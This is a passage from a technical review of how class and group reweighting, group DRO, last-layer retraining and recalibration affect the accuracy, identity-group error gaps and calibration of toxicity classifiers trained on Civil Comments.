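Idrissi and colleagues' table does not include average accuracy, so it does not show how the gains on the worst group affected it. Koh and colleagues reported both average and worst-group accuracy for the sixteen-cell WILDS version of Civil Comments. They used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and averaged five runs.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
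|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Class balance | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO on the two classes | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Equal cells for label and mention of Black people | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| Group DRO on the same four cells | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Class balance raised worst-group accuracy by 13.2 points but lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points, which is about 3,200 more errors on the 133,782 test comments. Dividing the data further by whether a comment mentions Black people brought little or no further benefit. Sampling equally from the resulting cells did worse than class balance on the test set but slightly better on the validation set (66.6% against 65.9%), so the order of the two may be due to chance. Koh and colleagues also tried two methods that add a penalty to equal-cell sampling to make the network treat the cells alike. These scored 65.6% and 66.3%, and tuning selected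 the weakest available penalty for both.

Zhai and colleagues, citing WILDS, write that in real applications such methods do not significantly improve on ordinary training even with early stopping. That is a fair description of the results on most of the WILDS datasets, but on Civil Comments every alternative beat ordinary training by at least 9.6 points.

Some of this gain may have been possible without retraining. In the earlier example with invented scores, either lowering the threshold or balancing the classes raises the lower of the two accuracies on identity comments from 57% to 78%. Removing the link between identity and label then adds another 6 points. Koh and colleagues did not test an ordinary classifier with a lower threshold, so their results do not show how much of the gain came from what the network learned and how much from a shift in the threshold.

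### Retraining only the last layer

Earlier research had found that refitting only the last layer on held-out comments sometimes helps even when those comments are as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues (2025) tested a possible explanation, but their measurements did not support it. They had first suspected that the network gives all the training comments in a class nearly identical internal representations, which the larger cells dominate, and that refitting on new comments would correct this. The representations had not converged in this way even after more than three times the usual training.

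They then varied the balance in both stages, making the smaller cells from 5% to 100% the size of the larger ones. To keep the comparison fair, they also trained the ordinary model on the held-out comments. Refitting the last layer clearly improved worst-group accuracy only if the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it reduced accuracy if the held-out set was less balanced. On Civil Comments, a refitted model scored almost the same as a model trained from the start on data with the held-out set's balance, with a correlation above 0.9 between the two scores.

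Balancing affects the last layer much as it affects the whole network, but the last layer is more stable. Worst-group accuracy can collapse when the entire network is trained with class weights or class sampling. Refitting the last layer of a poorly balanced network, however, recovered the worst-group accuracy of the best class-balanced network.

### Partial balancing and larger models

LaBonte and colleagues address the collapse with the mixture of discarding and sampling described earlier. Their best ratio on Civil Comments was three harmless comments for each toxic one. With the training counts used here, that ratio keeps all 30,515 toxic comments and about 91,500 of the 238,523 harmless ones. Sampling then makes batches half toxic, but each toxic comment appears only three times as often as a harmless one instead of almost eight times. Worst-group accuracy was 77.6%, higher than with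 class subsampling, class sampling or class weights alone. Keeping all the data and sampling at an intermediate ratio did worse because it corrects only part of the class imbalance.

The 77.6% is calculated over four cells, with all identities merged into one group, so it is not comparable with the sixteen-cell results from WILDS. According to LaBonte and colleagues, Idrissi and colleagues' results also use four cells. If so, partial class balancing, which used no identity labels in training, did better than group-class reweighting, which reached 72.0%, though the two teams also trained their models differently.

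The effect of model size depends on the balancing method. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned five sizes of BERT and found that larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy when the classes were suitably balanced. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable form of it, larger models did no better or did worse, and the harm was greatest on Civil Comments. Even with suitable balancing, worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments fell slightly once the models were large enough to classify every training comment correctly. This is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' results on photographs, where larger networks did worse when the training data was reweighted and better when some of it was discarded.

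The largest models in these scaling experiments had about 100 million parameters. Language models that now serve as safety classifiers can have billions, and their pretraining includes many more examples of how people use words like "gay". The BERT experiments don't show whether these larger models need balancing less or memorise a fine-tuning set faster.

### Where the benchmark stands

Newer methods have raised the sixteen-cell score only a little. In October 2026, Jo, Kim and colleagues compared twelve methods in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. The table shows nine of them. All except ordinary training use identity labels in the validation data.

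| Method | Identity labels used in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 92.1% | 58.6% |
| Last-layer retraining with equal cells | Yes | 92.0% | 58.0% |
| Last-layer retraining weighted towards errors (AFR) | No | 89.8% | 68.7% |
| CnC | No | 81.7% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 89.9% | 69.0% |
| JTT | No | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| POTER | No | 89.9% | 71.0% |
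| LISA | Yes | 89.2% | 72.6% |
| LEIA | No | 90.9% | 72.9% |

The best result, 72.9%, is 2.9 points above Koh and colleagues' best group DRO model and 3.7 points above their model with plain class balancing. The best method still misclassifies more than a quarter of the comments in its worst cell. Accuracy on a cell the size of toxic comments about Christians (1,260 in the test set) has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so small differences at the top of the table mean little.

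The methods differ more in how much average accuracy they lose than in worst-group accuracy. CnC and JTT have nearly the same worst-group accuracy, but CnC has lower average accuracy and makes about 12,600 more errors on the test set. LEIA, which adapts a trained model with a small number of extra parameters, raised worst-group accuracy by 14.3 points and lost only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

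The poor result that Jo and colleagues report for last-layer retraining with equal cells seems to contradict Hill and colleagues, probably because the two teams tested different things. Jo and colleagues list their version as using identity labels from the training data, so it may have refitted the last layer on comments the network had already learned to classify. Refitting on those comments would change the layer little.

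POTER, Jo and colleagues' own method, gives each comment its own weight instead of one weight per cell. It builds a reference set from the validation comments, with extra emphasis on the cells that are rare in training. It then compares training comments with reference comments that have the same label, and gives more weight to the training comments that match better. This is meant to avoid the main weakness of methods that emphasise comments with a high loss, which arises because mislabelled comments also have a high loss. When the researchers flipped 30% of the training labels in the bird photographs, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2%, and POTER's from 90.9% to 85.3%. They did not run this test on Civil Comments, where it would be useful because raters often disagree about what is toxic.

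### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

Worst-group accuracy measures accuracy on the weakest cell, not the gap between groups. In Koh and colleagues' classifier trained with group DRO on the two classes, the weakest cell was toxic comments about Christians, at 69.2%. That figure alone doesn't show that the errors were toxic comments the classifier missed, or that the same classifier had the false-positive gap of 20.4 points described in the first section.

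Accuracy on the worst group can improve while the false-positive gap between identity groups widens. Sulaiman and colleagues' penalty method raised the lowest accuracy in any of the sixteen cells from 58.3% to 70.7%, which would count as a large gain on a leaderboard, but it nearly doubled the false-positive gap between comments about Black people and comments about Christians.

Independence weighting can also lower worst-group accuracy while closing both error gaps. In the example with invented scores, it misses more toxic comments that mention an identity, so the lower of the two accuracies on identity comments falls from 57% to 49%. A developer who chose models by worst-group accuracy would reject this weighting, even though it closes the gaps and reduces false alarms on comments that mention identities.

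Worst-group accuracy also gives equal weight to false alarms and missed toxic comments, regardless of which is more common. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a site might want to weight the two errors differently or move the threshold. A site that mainly gets complaints about the removal of harmless comments by gay users would learn more from the eight false-positive rates than from the lowest of sixteen accuracies. Koh and colleagues published all sixteen accuracies for one of their models, so readers can calculate every gap, which they can't do from a table with only average and worst-group accuracy, like the one from Jo and colleagues.

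## What reweighting does to confidence and calibration

At a threshold of 0.5, a harmless comment that scores 0.51 and one that scores 0.99 count equally as errors. But a site that automatically removes comments scoring above 0.95 and sends less certain cases to moderators would delete the second comment and have a person review the first. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, found that sending moderators the comments a model is unsure about consistently worked better than the widely used method of choosing comments by toxicity score. Both automatic removal and this kind of review need scores that reflect how often the classifier is right.

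### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers sort comments into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its comments that are toxic. The expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the number of comments in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |tₘ − sₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of comments in bin m, tₘ is the share of them that are toxic, and sₘ is their average score. Suppose 100 comments are split into two bins. The first bin has 80 comments with an average score of 0.1, and 8 of them are toxic. The second has 20 comments with an average score of 0.9, and 12 of them are toxic. The first bin is calibrated and the second is off by 0.3, so the calibration error is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If a site removed every comment in the second bin, it would delete eight harmless comments instead of the two implied by the scores.

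A low overall calibration error can hide this. If those 100 comments were in a dataset with 900 perfectly calibrated ones, the overall error would be at most 0.006.

### Three classifiers compared

The most direct measurements for toxicity classifiers come from Surana, who trained DistilBERT on 160,000 Civil Comments in three ways: ordinary training, group-class weights capped at 50, and group DRO. The test set had 20,000 comments. Surana calculated 95% bootstrap intervals by resampling the test comments with replacement 1,000 times and recalculating the result each time.

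Reweighting changed how comments about identities ranked against background comments. A low BPSN AUC suggests false alarms on comments about an identity, and a low BNSP AUC suggests missed abuse in those comments. Surana did not report BNSP AUC for groups with fewer than 50 toxic test comments.

| Identity | Test comments | BPSN AUC, ordinary | BPSN AUC, reweighted | BNSP AUC, ordinary | BNSP AUC, reweighted |
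|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 276 | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.948 | 0.830 |
| Black | 146 | 0.764 | 0.822 | – | – |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.823 | 0.910 | – | – |
| Gay/lesbian | 129 | 0.801 | 0.917 | – | – |
| Jewish | 83 | 0.850 | 0.928 | – | – |
| Christian | 474 | 0.912 | 0.972 | 0.951 | 0.831 |
| Female | 566 | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.954 | 0.852 |
| Male | 506 | 0.865 | 0.925 | 0.964 | 0.857 |

BPSN AUC rose for all eight identities, but BNSP AUC fell for all four where Surana could measure it, and in each case it fell by more than BPSN AUC rose. For example, a toxic comment that mentions women scored higher than a harmless background comment 95.4% of the time before reweighting and 85.2% after. BPSN AUC was then higher than BNSP AUC in all four groups, so the weights may have lowered the scores of comments that mention identities too much. The ranking within each group stayed about the same, and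 overall AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.926.

Group DRO produced a smaller version of the same trade-off. For comments that mention women, it raised BPSN AUC to 0.892 and lowered BNSP AUC to 0.926. Its overall AUC was 0.928.

The next table shows two gaps between each group and the background comments. The error gap is the difference in the share of wrong decisions at a threshold of 0.5, and the calibration gap is the difference in calibration error.

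| Identity | Error gap, ordinary | Error gap, reweighted | Calibration gap, ordinary | Calibration gap, reweighted | Calibration gap, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.199 | 0.217 | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Black | 0.167 | 0.228 | 0.085 | 0.230 | 0.027 |
| Muslim | 0.093 | 0.069 | 0.061 | 0.092 | −0.014 |
| Gay/lesbian | 0.165 | 0.126 | 0.087 | 0.153 | −0.004 |
| Jewish | 0.116 | – | 0.134 | 0.160 | 0.011 |
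| Christian | 0.038 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.049 | −0.008 |
| Female | 0.036 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.069 | 0.007 |
| Male | 0.051 | 0.059 | 0.033 | 0.085 | 0.010 |

Reweighting widened the error gap for four groups and narrowed it for three. These changes are small. The increase for comments about Black people is about nine of 146 comments, and the decrease for comments about gay and lesbian people is about five of 129. The error gap combines false alarms with missed toxic comments, so it doesn't show which of the two changed.

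The calibration gap grew for every group and roughly tripled for comments about white and Black people. Calibration error on the background comments rose only from 0.010 to 0.025.

### Confident mistakes

On comments about white people, the classifier's error gap grew by only 0.018 after reweighting, but its calibration gap grew by 0.155. The classifier was therefore wrong about as often as before, but much more certain when it was wrong.

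The two gaps also became nearly equal, at 0.217 and 0.232 for comments about white people and 0.228 and 0.230 for comments about Black people. Extreme scores would produce this pattern. If a classifier scores every comment exactly 0 or 1, each wrong decision is off by 1 and each right one by 0, so the calibration error equals the error rate.

Surana also found that reweighting lowered the average score of harmless comments, from 0.214 to 0.129 for those about white people, from 0.147 to 0.082 for Muslims and from 0.167 to 0.076 for gay and lesbian people. Most of these comments were therefore less likely to be removed. But 3.8%, 2.5% and 4.3% of the comments in the three groups now scored above 0.99, while none had after ordinary training. Judging by the rounded percentages, that is about seven, five and four comments. Group DRO put between 1.5% and 3.3% above 0.99 and raised the average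 score in all three groups.

The score of one of the comments, "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks," rose from 0.68 to 0.99 after reweighting. A site that removes comments above 0.95 would have sent it to a moderator before reweighting and would delete it afterwards. Surana lists five harmless comments that the classifiers scored highly, but one of them calls people "Nazi scum", so raters may well have disagreed about it.

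### Small groups and unchecked comments

Surana concludes that even ordinary training leaves every identity group significantly miscalibrated, but much of that gap could be an effect of group size. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) explain in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* that measures like ECE add up absolute differences, so chance differences in opposite directions do not cancel out. If a bin is perfectly calibrated and its measured difference has a standard error of σ, the average absolute difference is σ · √(2/π), or about 0.8σ, rather than zero. They tested one type of risk model on heart attack patients with a closely related measure. The same models had an average error of 0.0130 in samples of 500 patients and 0.0044 in samples of 32,000. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) had already given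 the same warning about comparing groups of different sizes.

By a rough calculation, chance alone could account for much of the calibration error that Surana measured after ordinary training. The calculation assumes a perfectly calibrated classifier that puts half of a group's comments in the lowest of Surana's 15 bins and spreads the rest evenly over the other 14. For the 83 comments about Jewish people, chance would then produce an error of about 0.11, and Surana measured 0.144. The expected and measured errors are 0.04 and 0.039 for the 566 comments about women, and 0.007 and 0.010 for the 18,217 background comments. The error for white people stands out more, at 0.087 against about 0.06 expected from chance.

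The bootstrap does not correct for this. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that redrawing the data adds the same kind of noise again and shifts the interval upwards. Surana's intervals show signs of this shift. After ordinary training, the calibration gap for comments about Black people is 0.085, close to the bottom of its interval of 0.077 to 0.180.

Group size cannot explain the increase after reweighting, because the test comments were the same. For comments about white people, the intervals do not overlap (0.064 to 0.144 before reweighting, 0.182 to 0.288 after). For comments about Jewish people, the change from 0.134 to 0.160 could easily be due to chance.

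However, the effect of group size may exaggerate the contrast with group DRO, which Surana says eliminates the calibration gaps but leaves calibration poor everywhere. Chance adds little to the measured error when the true error is large, and the background comments had an error of 0.118 under group DRO. Surana also reports an overall error of 0.134, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The background comments make up 91% of the test set, so the rest would need an error of about 0.30, but no identity group was above 0.145.

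Surana's 91% share of background comments almost certainly includes comments that raters never checked for identities. A majority of raters marked an identity in about 42% of the checked comments, but those comments make up only about 9.5% of the full 1.8 million. Surana's share of identity comments is 8.9%, close to the figure for the full set. Counting unchecked comments as background probably makes the gaps look smaller than they are.

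The test groups also seem to overlap, even though Surana describes assigning each comment to the first identity found. The groups contain 2,427 comments in total, but only 1,783 test comments mention an identity. The intervals reflect the choice of test comments, not the variation between training runs. All three classifiers also use the same small model.

A larger test suggests that some miscalibration after ordinary training is real. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) used DistilBERT on the WILDS version of Civil Comments, where each identity group has thousands of test comments. The smoothed calibration error in the worst group was 0.119. The paper reports no figure for background comments, so it is unclear how much of the miscalibration was specific to identities.

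### How much the shift in log-odds explains

In Surana's data, group-class weights would add a constant of about 2.5 to an ideal classifier's log-odds for background comments and about 0.7 for comments about white people, roughly a third of which are toxic.

This shift should damage the calibration of background comments most. In the earlier example with invented scores, group-class balance gives a calibration error of 0.19 for background comments and 0.15 for identity comments. Surana measured the opposite pattern, with errors of 0.025 for background comments and 0.257 for comments about white people.

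A constant upward shift would also have raised the average score of harmless comments, but the averages fell. It also cannot explain the scores above 0.99. A comment needs an original score of about 0.98 to pass 0.99 after a shift of 0.7 in log-odds. Ordinary training scored only about one of the harmless comments about white people above 0.9, so at most about one could have passed 0.99, but about seven did.

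The change in ranking fits the theory, since comments about identities moved down relative to background comments. The calibration results mostly do not fit it, and subtracting the known shift would do little to correct the scores. It would lower a score of 0.99 for a comment about white people only to 0.98. For a background comment, it would lower a score of 0.5 to about 0.08, even though the background scores were already nearly right.

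Overfitting is a more likely explanation. The weights gave each identity group about as much total influence as the background comments, unless the cap applied. If the training data had the same mix as the test data, the average comment about white people counted about 66 times as much as the average background comment. A network trained on a few thousand comments with such large weights may memorise them and then give extreme scores to similar ones. Surana did not report calibration on the training comments, which would help test this explanation.

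### Temperature scaling and separate thresholds

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct overconfident scores after training. The developer divides every log-odds by a number T, chosen on held-out data:

log-odds of corrected score = (log-odds of score) / T

With T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91, while 0.5 stays at 0.5. Temperature scaling can make scores more or less extreme, but it cannot undo a shift, because that requires adding or subtracting a constant. It also uses the same T for every group.

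Surana's search found that a temperature of T = 1, which changes nothing, was best for all three classifiers. Surana explains that ordinary training needed no overall correction, that reweighting had caused errors mainly in the identity groups, and that group DRO had broken the link between confidence and correctness. The first two explanations are plausible because 91% of the comments are background. But it is odd that the search also returned exactly 1 for group DRO, which had an overall calibration error of 0.134. A second search would be worthwhile before ruling out temperature scaling.

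Separate thresholds for each identity did little better. Surana searched between 0.1 and 0.9 for the threshold that brought each group's error rate closest to that of background comments on the validation data. On the test data, the error gap for white people fell only from 0.199 to 0.197, while the gap grew from 0.093 to 0.112 for Muslims and from 0.036 to 0.047 for women.

Surana attributes this to a small number of harmless comments with extreme scores, which no threshold can separate from toxic ones. That may be true after reweighting, but the published results for separate thresholds come from the ordinary classifier, which gave hardly any harmless comments extreme scores. The classifier's poor ranking of comments within the groups is a better explanation. Among comments about white people, a toxic comment outranked a harmless one only 76% of the time, so any threshold would misclassify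 many comments. The validation groups were presumably as small as the test groups, which would also make the chosen thresholds unreliable.

Adjusting scores separately can work better on other data. For photographs of faces and birds, *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) reports that rescaling an ordinary classifier's scores by attribute made it competitive with group DRO.

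### Leaving uncertain comments to people

With abstention, the classifier decides only the comments it is confident about and leaves the rest to moderators. Surana measured confidence by how close a score is to 0 or 1. When the ordinary classifier abstained on the least certain fifth of comments, its error rate on the others fell from 5.35% to 1.26%. The error gap for Muslims fell from 0.093 to 0.008, but the gap for white people fell only from 0.199 to 0.135.

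Letting a classifier abstain on comments it is unsure about fails to reduce its error rate for a group when many of its errors there are confident ones. Suppose a classifier is confidently right on 50 of 100 comments, confidently wrong on 20 and unsure about 30, of which it would get 25 right. Its error rate on all 100 comments is 25%. If moderators handle the 30 uncertain comments, the classifier is wrong on 20 of the remaining 70, or 29%.

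Reweighting creates more high-confidence errors. Surana found that as the classifiers left more comments to people, the error rate on the remaining comments fell less steeply for the reweighted classifier than for the ordinary one. With group DRO, the error rate rose.

This last result conflicts with an earlier study. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested abstention on five datasets, including Civil Comments split into cells by label and by whether a comment mentions Christianity. After ordinary training, abstention raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but on Civil Comments it sometimes lowered accuracy in the worst cell and sometimes raised it. After group DRO, abstention consistently raised accuracy in the worst cell.

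Jones and colleagues attribute the difference to how errors are distributed. If the classifier's confidence across a group's right and wrong decisions follows a bell-shaped curve, abstention raises the group's accuracy when more than half of the decisions were already right, and lowers it when fewer than half were. Group DRO brings the groups' accuracies closer together, so abstention works more evenly across them. Surana's version may not have done this properly. Even after Surana reduced the step size for updating the weights, background comments held 83% of the group weight, although the method is supposed to give more weight to the groups with the highest loss. The finding that group DRO and abstention do not work together may therefore be specific to this training run.

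Newer moderation models also vary in how useful their confidence is. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports that one model, Jev-full, was right on 69.5% of all cases and on 84.5% of the roughly half where its confidence was at least 0.8. It also reports that the confidence of another model, Laya, was not a reliable way to decide which cases to automate. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that the calibration error of the language model Qwen2.5-32B ranged from 0.057 to 0.225 across seven benchmarks, so calibration still needs to be checked when using a larger model.

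### Recalibrating on held-out comments

Research outside toxicity detection suggests that how much calibration suffers depends on how the data is balanced. For the decision-tree models in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, the average calibration error was 0.052 without balancing, 0.058 with class weights, 0.064 when examples from the rarer class were duplicated and 0.186 when examples from the larger class were removed. In the most extreme case, removing examples left only about 50 for training, and a model trained on equally few examples without that method did just as badly. Class weights may have had so little effect because half of these models were forests grown until they fitted the training data closely. Andersen and colleagues also found that resampling often made the probabilities from medical risk models substantially worse.

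Few researchers would notice such damage to calibration. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the resampling method SMOTE, found that none of the 71 empirical studies it covered reported a measure of calibration.

Developers who balance their data can recalibrate the classifier on held-out comments with a realistic toxic share. Platt scaling fits a curve with two parameters, so unlike temperature scaling it can shift scores as well as stretch them. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it requires only that corrected scores never reverse the order of the original ones. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Platt scaling reduced the calibration error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021. The formula for undoing a known change in class shares did not help, because SMOTE also creates new examples. The formula could fail for the same reason when developers add generated comments. Recalibration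 may not always be enough, since the SMOTE review cites simulations in which it could not fully repair the damage.

Applying the same correction to every comment would not fix errors concentrated in a few identity groups. Jin and colleagues instead trained small decision trees on held-out comments to correct each score, using the original score and the identities the comment mentions. The correction can differ between a comment about Muslims that scores 0.9 and one that scores 0.3. This method reduced the calibration error in the worst group from 0.119 to 0.025, while correcting only each group's average score reduced it to 0.071. They did not try the method on a reweighted classifier. Like separate thresholds, the method needs identity labels for every new comment.

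Such a correction would lower the scores of confident false positives if the held-out data contained enough of them, but it would not improve the classifier's ability to distinguish those comments from toxic ones. A dataset with only 276 comments about white people, like Surana's test set, would also have very few scores above 0.99 from which to estimate the correction.

Recalibrating each group can also bring back the unequal error rates that the weights were meant to remove. For an ideal classifier, recalibration exactly restores the scores that ordinary training would produce. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) showed that a classifier with calibrated scores can have equal rates across groups for only one kind of error, such as false negatives, and that any method of achieving this is no better than replacing some of an existing classifier's predictions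 at random.

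## When balancing cannot equalise errors

A developer who gives up calibrated scores may still not get equal error rates. In the worked example, balancing label and identity jointly closed both gaps because abuse looked the same in both groups and only the base rates differed. Schrouff and colleagues worked out the conditions that real data must meet for joint balancing to succeed. They focused on joint balancing because balancing only the classes or only the groups leaves label and identity linked.

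### What has to be true of the data

Schrouff and colleagues divide the features of a text into three kinds. For comments, these would be:

- features related to the label but not to the identity, such as "you are an idiot"
- features related to the identity but not to the label, such as the name of a religion
- entangled features, which are related to both, such as a slur

Let *a* stand for the features related only to the label, and *r* for all the others. Schrouff and colleagues proved that a classifier trained on jointly balanced data relies only on *a* if two conditions hold in the original data:

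1. Among comments about the same identity, *r* has no connection with toxicity or with *a*.
2. Among comments with the same label, *a* has the same distribution for every identity.

To see why, write y for the label and z for the identity. Balancing makes y and z independent, so the weighted share of comments with features *a* and *r* and label y is

Σ_z P(a, r | y, z) · P(y) · P(z)

Under the two conditions, P(a, r | y, z) equals P(a | y) · P(r | z), and the sum becomes

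P(r) · P(a | y) · P(y)

The factor P(r) is the same for toxic and harmless comments, so it cancels when the classifier computes the probability of toxicity. By the second condition, the classifier's error rates are then equal across identities. They also stay the same on a site where the link between identity and toxicity is stronger, weaker or reversed, as long as the distribution of comments within each cell is unchanged.

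The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may also work on some data that violate them.

### Whether the text or the label comes first

The second condition often depends on which came first, the text or the label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with reviews. A film critic writes a text to reflect an opinion already expressed in a star rating, so the label causes the text. Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the label.

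When the text causes the label, anything else that influences the label can break the second condition. Suppose people who buy books vote "helpful" more readily than people who buy shoes. A mediocre book review may then get as many votes as a good shoe review, so the reviews labelled helpful will differ in quality between the two products.

Toxicity labels resemble the helpfulness votes because raters judge a finished comment. The label could be treated as a cause of the text if it reflects hostility the author felt before writing, but only if raters detect that hostility equally well whatever identity the comment mentions.

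Suppose 1,000 comments mention an identity and 1,000 do not, and each group has 800 polite, 100 borderline and 100 abusive comments. Raters label the abusive comments toxic and the polite ones harmless, but they label a borderline comment toxic only if it mentions an identity. As a result, 20% of the comments that mention an identity are labelled toxic, compared with 10% of those that do not.

Independence weighting brings both shares to 15%, but every borderline comment keeps its label. A classifier that can detect the identity therefore still learns to flag borderline comments that mention it, but not the others. The weights also create a difference in the share of abusive comments, which was 10% in both groups and is now 7.5% in the identity group and 15% in the background group.

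Equal error rates are the wrong goal in this example. A classifier that flags only the abusive comments treats both groups alike, but according to the raters' labels it misses half of the toxic identity comments and none of the toxic background comments. Veitch and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the label causes the text, a classifier whose output would not change if the identity changed has equal error rates across groups. If the text causes the label and a common cause links label and identity, such a classifier instead gives each group the same distribution of scores.

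Balancing can still work when the text causes the label, provided that no feature is entangled and the link between label and identity arose only from which comments researchers collected. In that case, Veitch and colleagues' result again supports equal error rates. Zhang and colleagues assumed this kind of selection when they derived their weights.

### Experiments with digits and reviews

Schrouff and colleagues tested these cases on data they had altered themselves, so they knew how the links arose. One task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is below five. They replaced the top of each image with red or blue noise and made red much more common for one label. In the other task, described earlier, BERT predicts the helpfulness of Amazon reviews with altered words. The error gap in the table is the average of the gaps for the two labels.

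| Training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy with no link | Worst-group accuracy with no link | Error gap with no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour linked to label | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Digits, jointly balanced | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Digits, jointly balanced, second marker | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Digits, jointly balanced, entangled colour | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
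| Reviews, class balance | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Reviews, jointly balanced | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

Balancing worked almost perfectly when colour was the only misleading cue. The network's internal representation no longer even revealed the colour of the noise.

As the second marker, the researchers added a green cross on the left or right of each image. The cross's position was related to the digit, but they balanced only the colour. The network then relied on the cross, and its accuracy dropped when the cross's position stopped being informative.

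In the entangled version, the colour depended on the digit as well as on the hidden group. One colour appeared only with low digits, even in the balanced data. A network that learned to classify every digit in that colour as low would misclassify all the high digits shown in it in the test, which would explain the accuracy of zero in the worst cell.

On the reviews, accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.57 after balancing. Schrouff and colleagues consider this a large loss of accuracy, but they tested each model on data like its own training data, so the class-balanced model could still exploit the altered words. On reviews where the altered words carried no information, balancing raised accuracy slightly, from 0.56 to 0.58. Their experiments with a fairness penalty are better evidence that balancing can reduce accuracy. In those experiments, models trained on the original data were generally more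 accurate than models trained on balanced data with a similar penalty.

### Why a fairness penalty can backfire

If error rates still differ between groups after balancing, a developer can add to the training loss a penalty that grows as the groups' scores diverge. One version compares all the scores of the two groups, and another compares scores only among examples with the same label. Veitch and colleagues recommend the first version when the text causes the label and a common cause links label and group, and the second when the label causes the text.

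The first version can conflict with balancing. In the invented example, a classifier that flags only abusive comments flags 10% of each group in the original data, so it incurs no penalty. After independence weighting, the same classifier flags 7.5% of the identity group and 15% of the background group, so the penalty pushes training away from a classifier that treats both groups alike.

Schrouff and colleagues saw this conflict on the Amazon reviews. On the original data, a medium or strong penalty kept accuracy nearly constant as they varied the link between the altered words and helpfulness. But a medium penalty made accuracy depend more on that link when the data was balanced.

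On the digits with the green cross, the second version discouraged the network from using anything related to colour, and the network probably relied on the cross alone. Worst-group accuracy dropped to chance level, so balancing without the penalty was better. With entangled colour, however, a medium penalty on balanced data markedly improved worst-group accuracy. A developer who doesn't know how the links in a dataset arose should therefore test balancing and the penalty separately before combining them.

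When the task was to detect blond hair in the celebrity photographs, using a penalty without balancing the data reduced the error gap between men and women to 0.001. But worst-group accuracy was only 0.15, presumably because the network rarely predicted blond hair for anyone.

### Length and topic

Comments have many features that could act like the green cross. Toxic comments tend to be short, which is why Dixon and colleagues matched their added passages by length. If a developer balances only label and identity, the classifier can still treat shortness as a sign of toxicity. Harmless comments about an identity will then be wrongly flagged more often if they are shorter than other harmless comments.

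Differences in topic can also keep error rates unequal after balancing. Suppose that arguments about immigration are often toxic, and that harmless comments about Muslims mention immigration more often than harmless comments about Christians do. Balancing the training data across the two religions does not stop the classifier from learning that immigration predicts toxicity, so it will wrongly flag a larger share of the harmless comments about Muslims than of those about Christians.

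Most datasets are too small to balance on every such feature. Nine identity groups, two labels, five ranges of length and ten topics make 900 cells. The WILDS training set would average about 300 comments per cell, and many cells would have far fewer. A developer can instead estimate the weights with a model, as Zhang and colleagues did for identity and length, but still has to know which features matter.

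### Words that carry both identity and toxicity

Slurs are entangled because their presence depends on both whom a comment is about and whether it is abusive. A calculation by Schrouff and colleagues also applies to comments. Suppose a dataset has 100 toxic and 100 harmless comments that mention an identity, and the same numbers that don't. A word appears in every comment except the harmless ones that don't mention the identity. Of the 300 comments with the word, 200 are toxic, so a classifier that uses only this word gives them a score of 0.67. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags all the harmless comments that mention the identity and none of the other harmless ones, although the data are balanced.

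Real identity words also seem to carry information about toxicity. When Schäfer and colleagues masked the 751 words most strongly associated with identities in Civil Comments, their model's F1 score for toxic comments fell from 0.64 to 0.55. Some of the drop may have come from masking ordinary words such as "world", which their automatically generated list included.

Reclaimed slurs are the hardest case. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review the results of HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate-speech classifiers. Four models correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but almost all of those with harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues attribute this gap to training data, which contain many harmless uses of swear words but few of reclaimed slurs. Newer systems still struggle with harmless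 texts that resemble harmful ones. The researchers tested five open systems in eleven languages, and in 51 of the 55 combinations the system was worse than native speakers at telling the two apart.

More harmless examples of a slur would help only if the text shows how its author meant the word. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, made 109 templates from tweets by non-binary people and inserted slurs into them. Six gender-queer raters judged whether each text was harmful, once assuming that its author belonged to the group the slur refers to and once assuming that they didn't. If the two judgments differ and the text doesn't show whether the author belongs to the group, no set of weights can make a classifier right in both cases.

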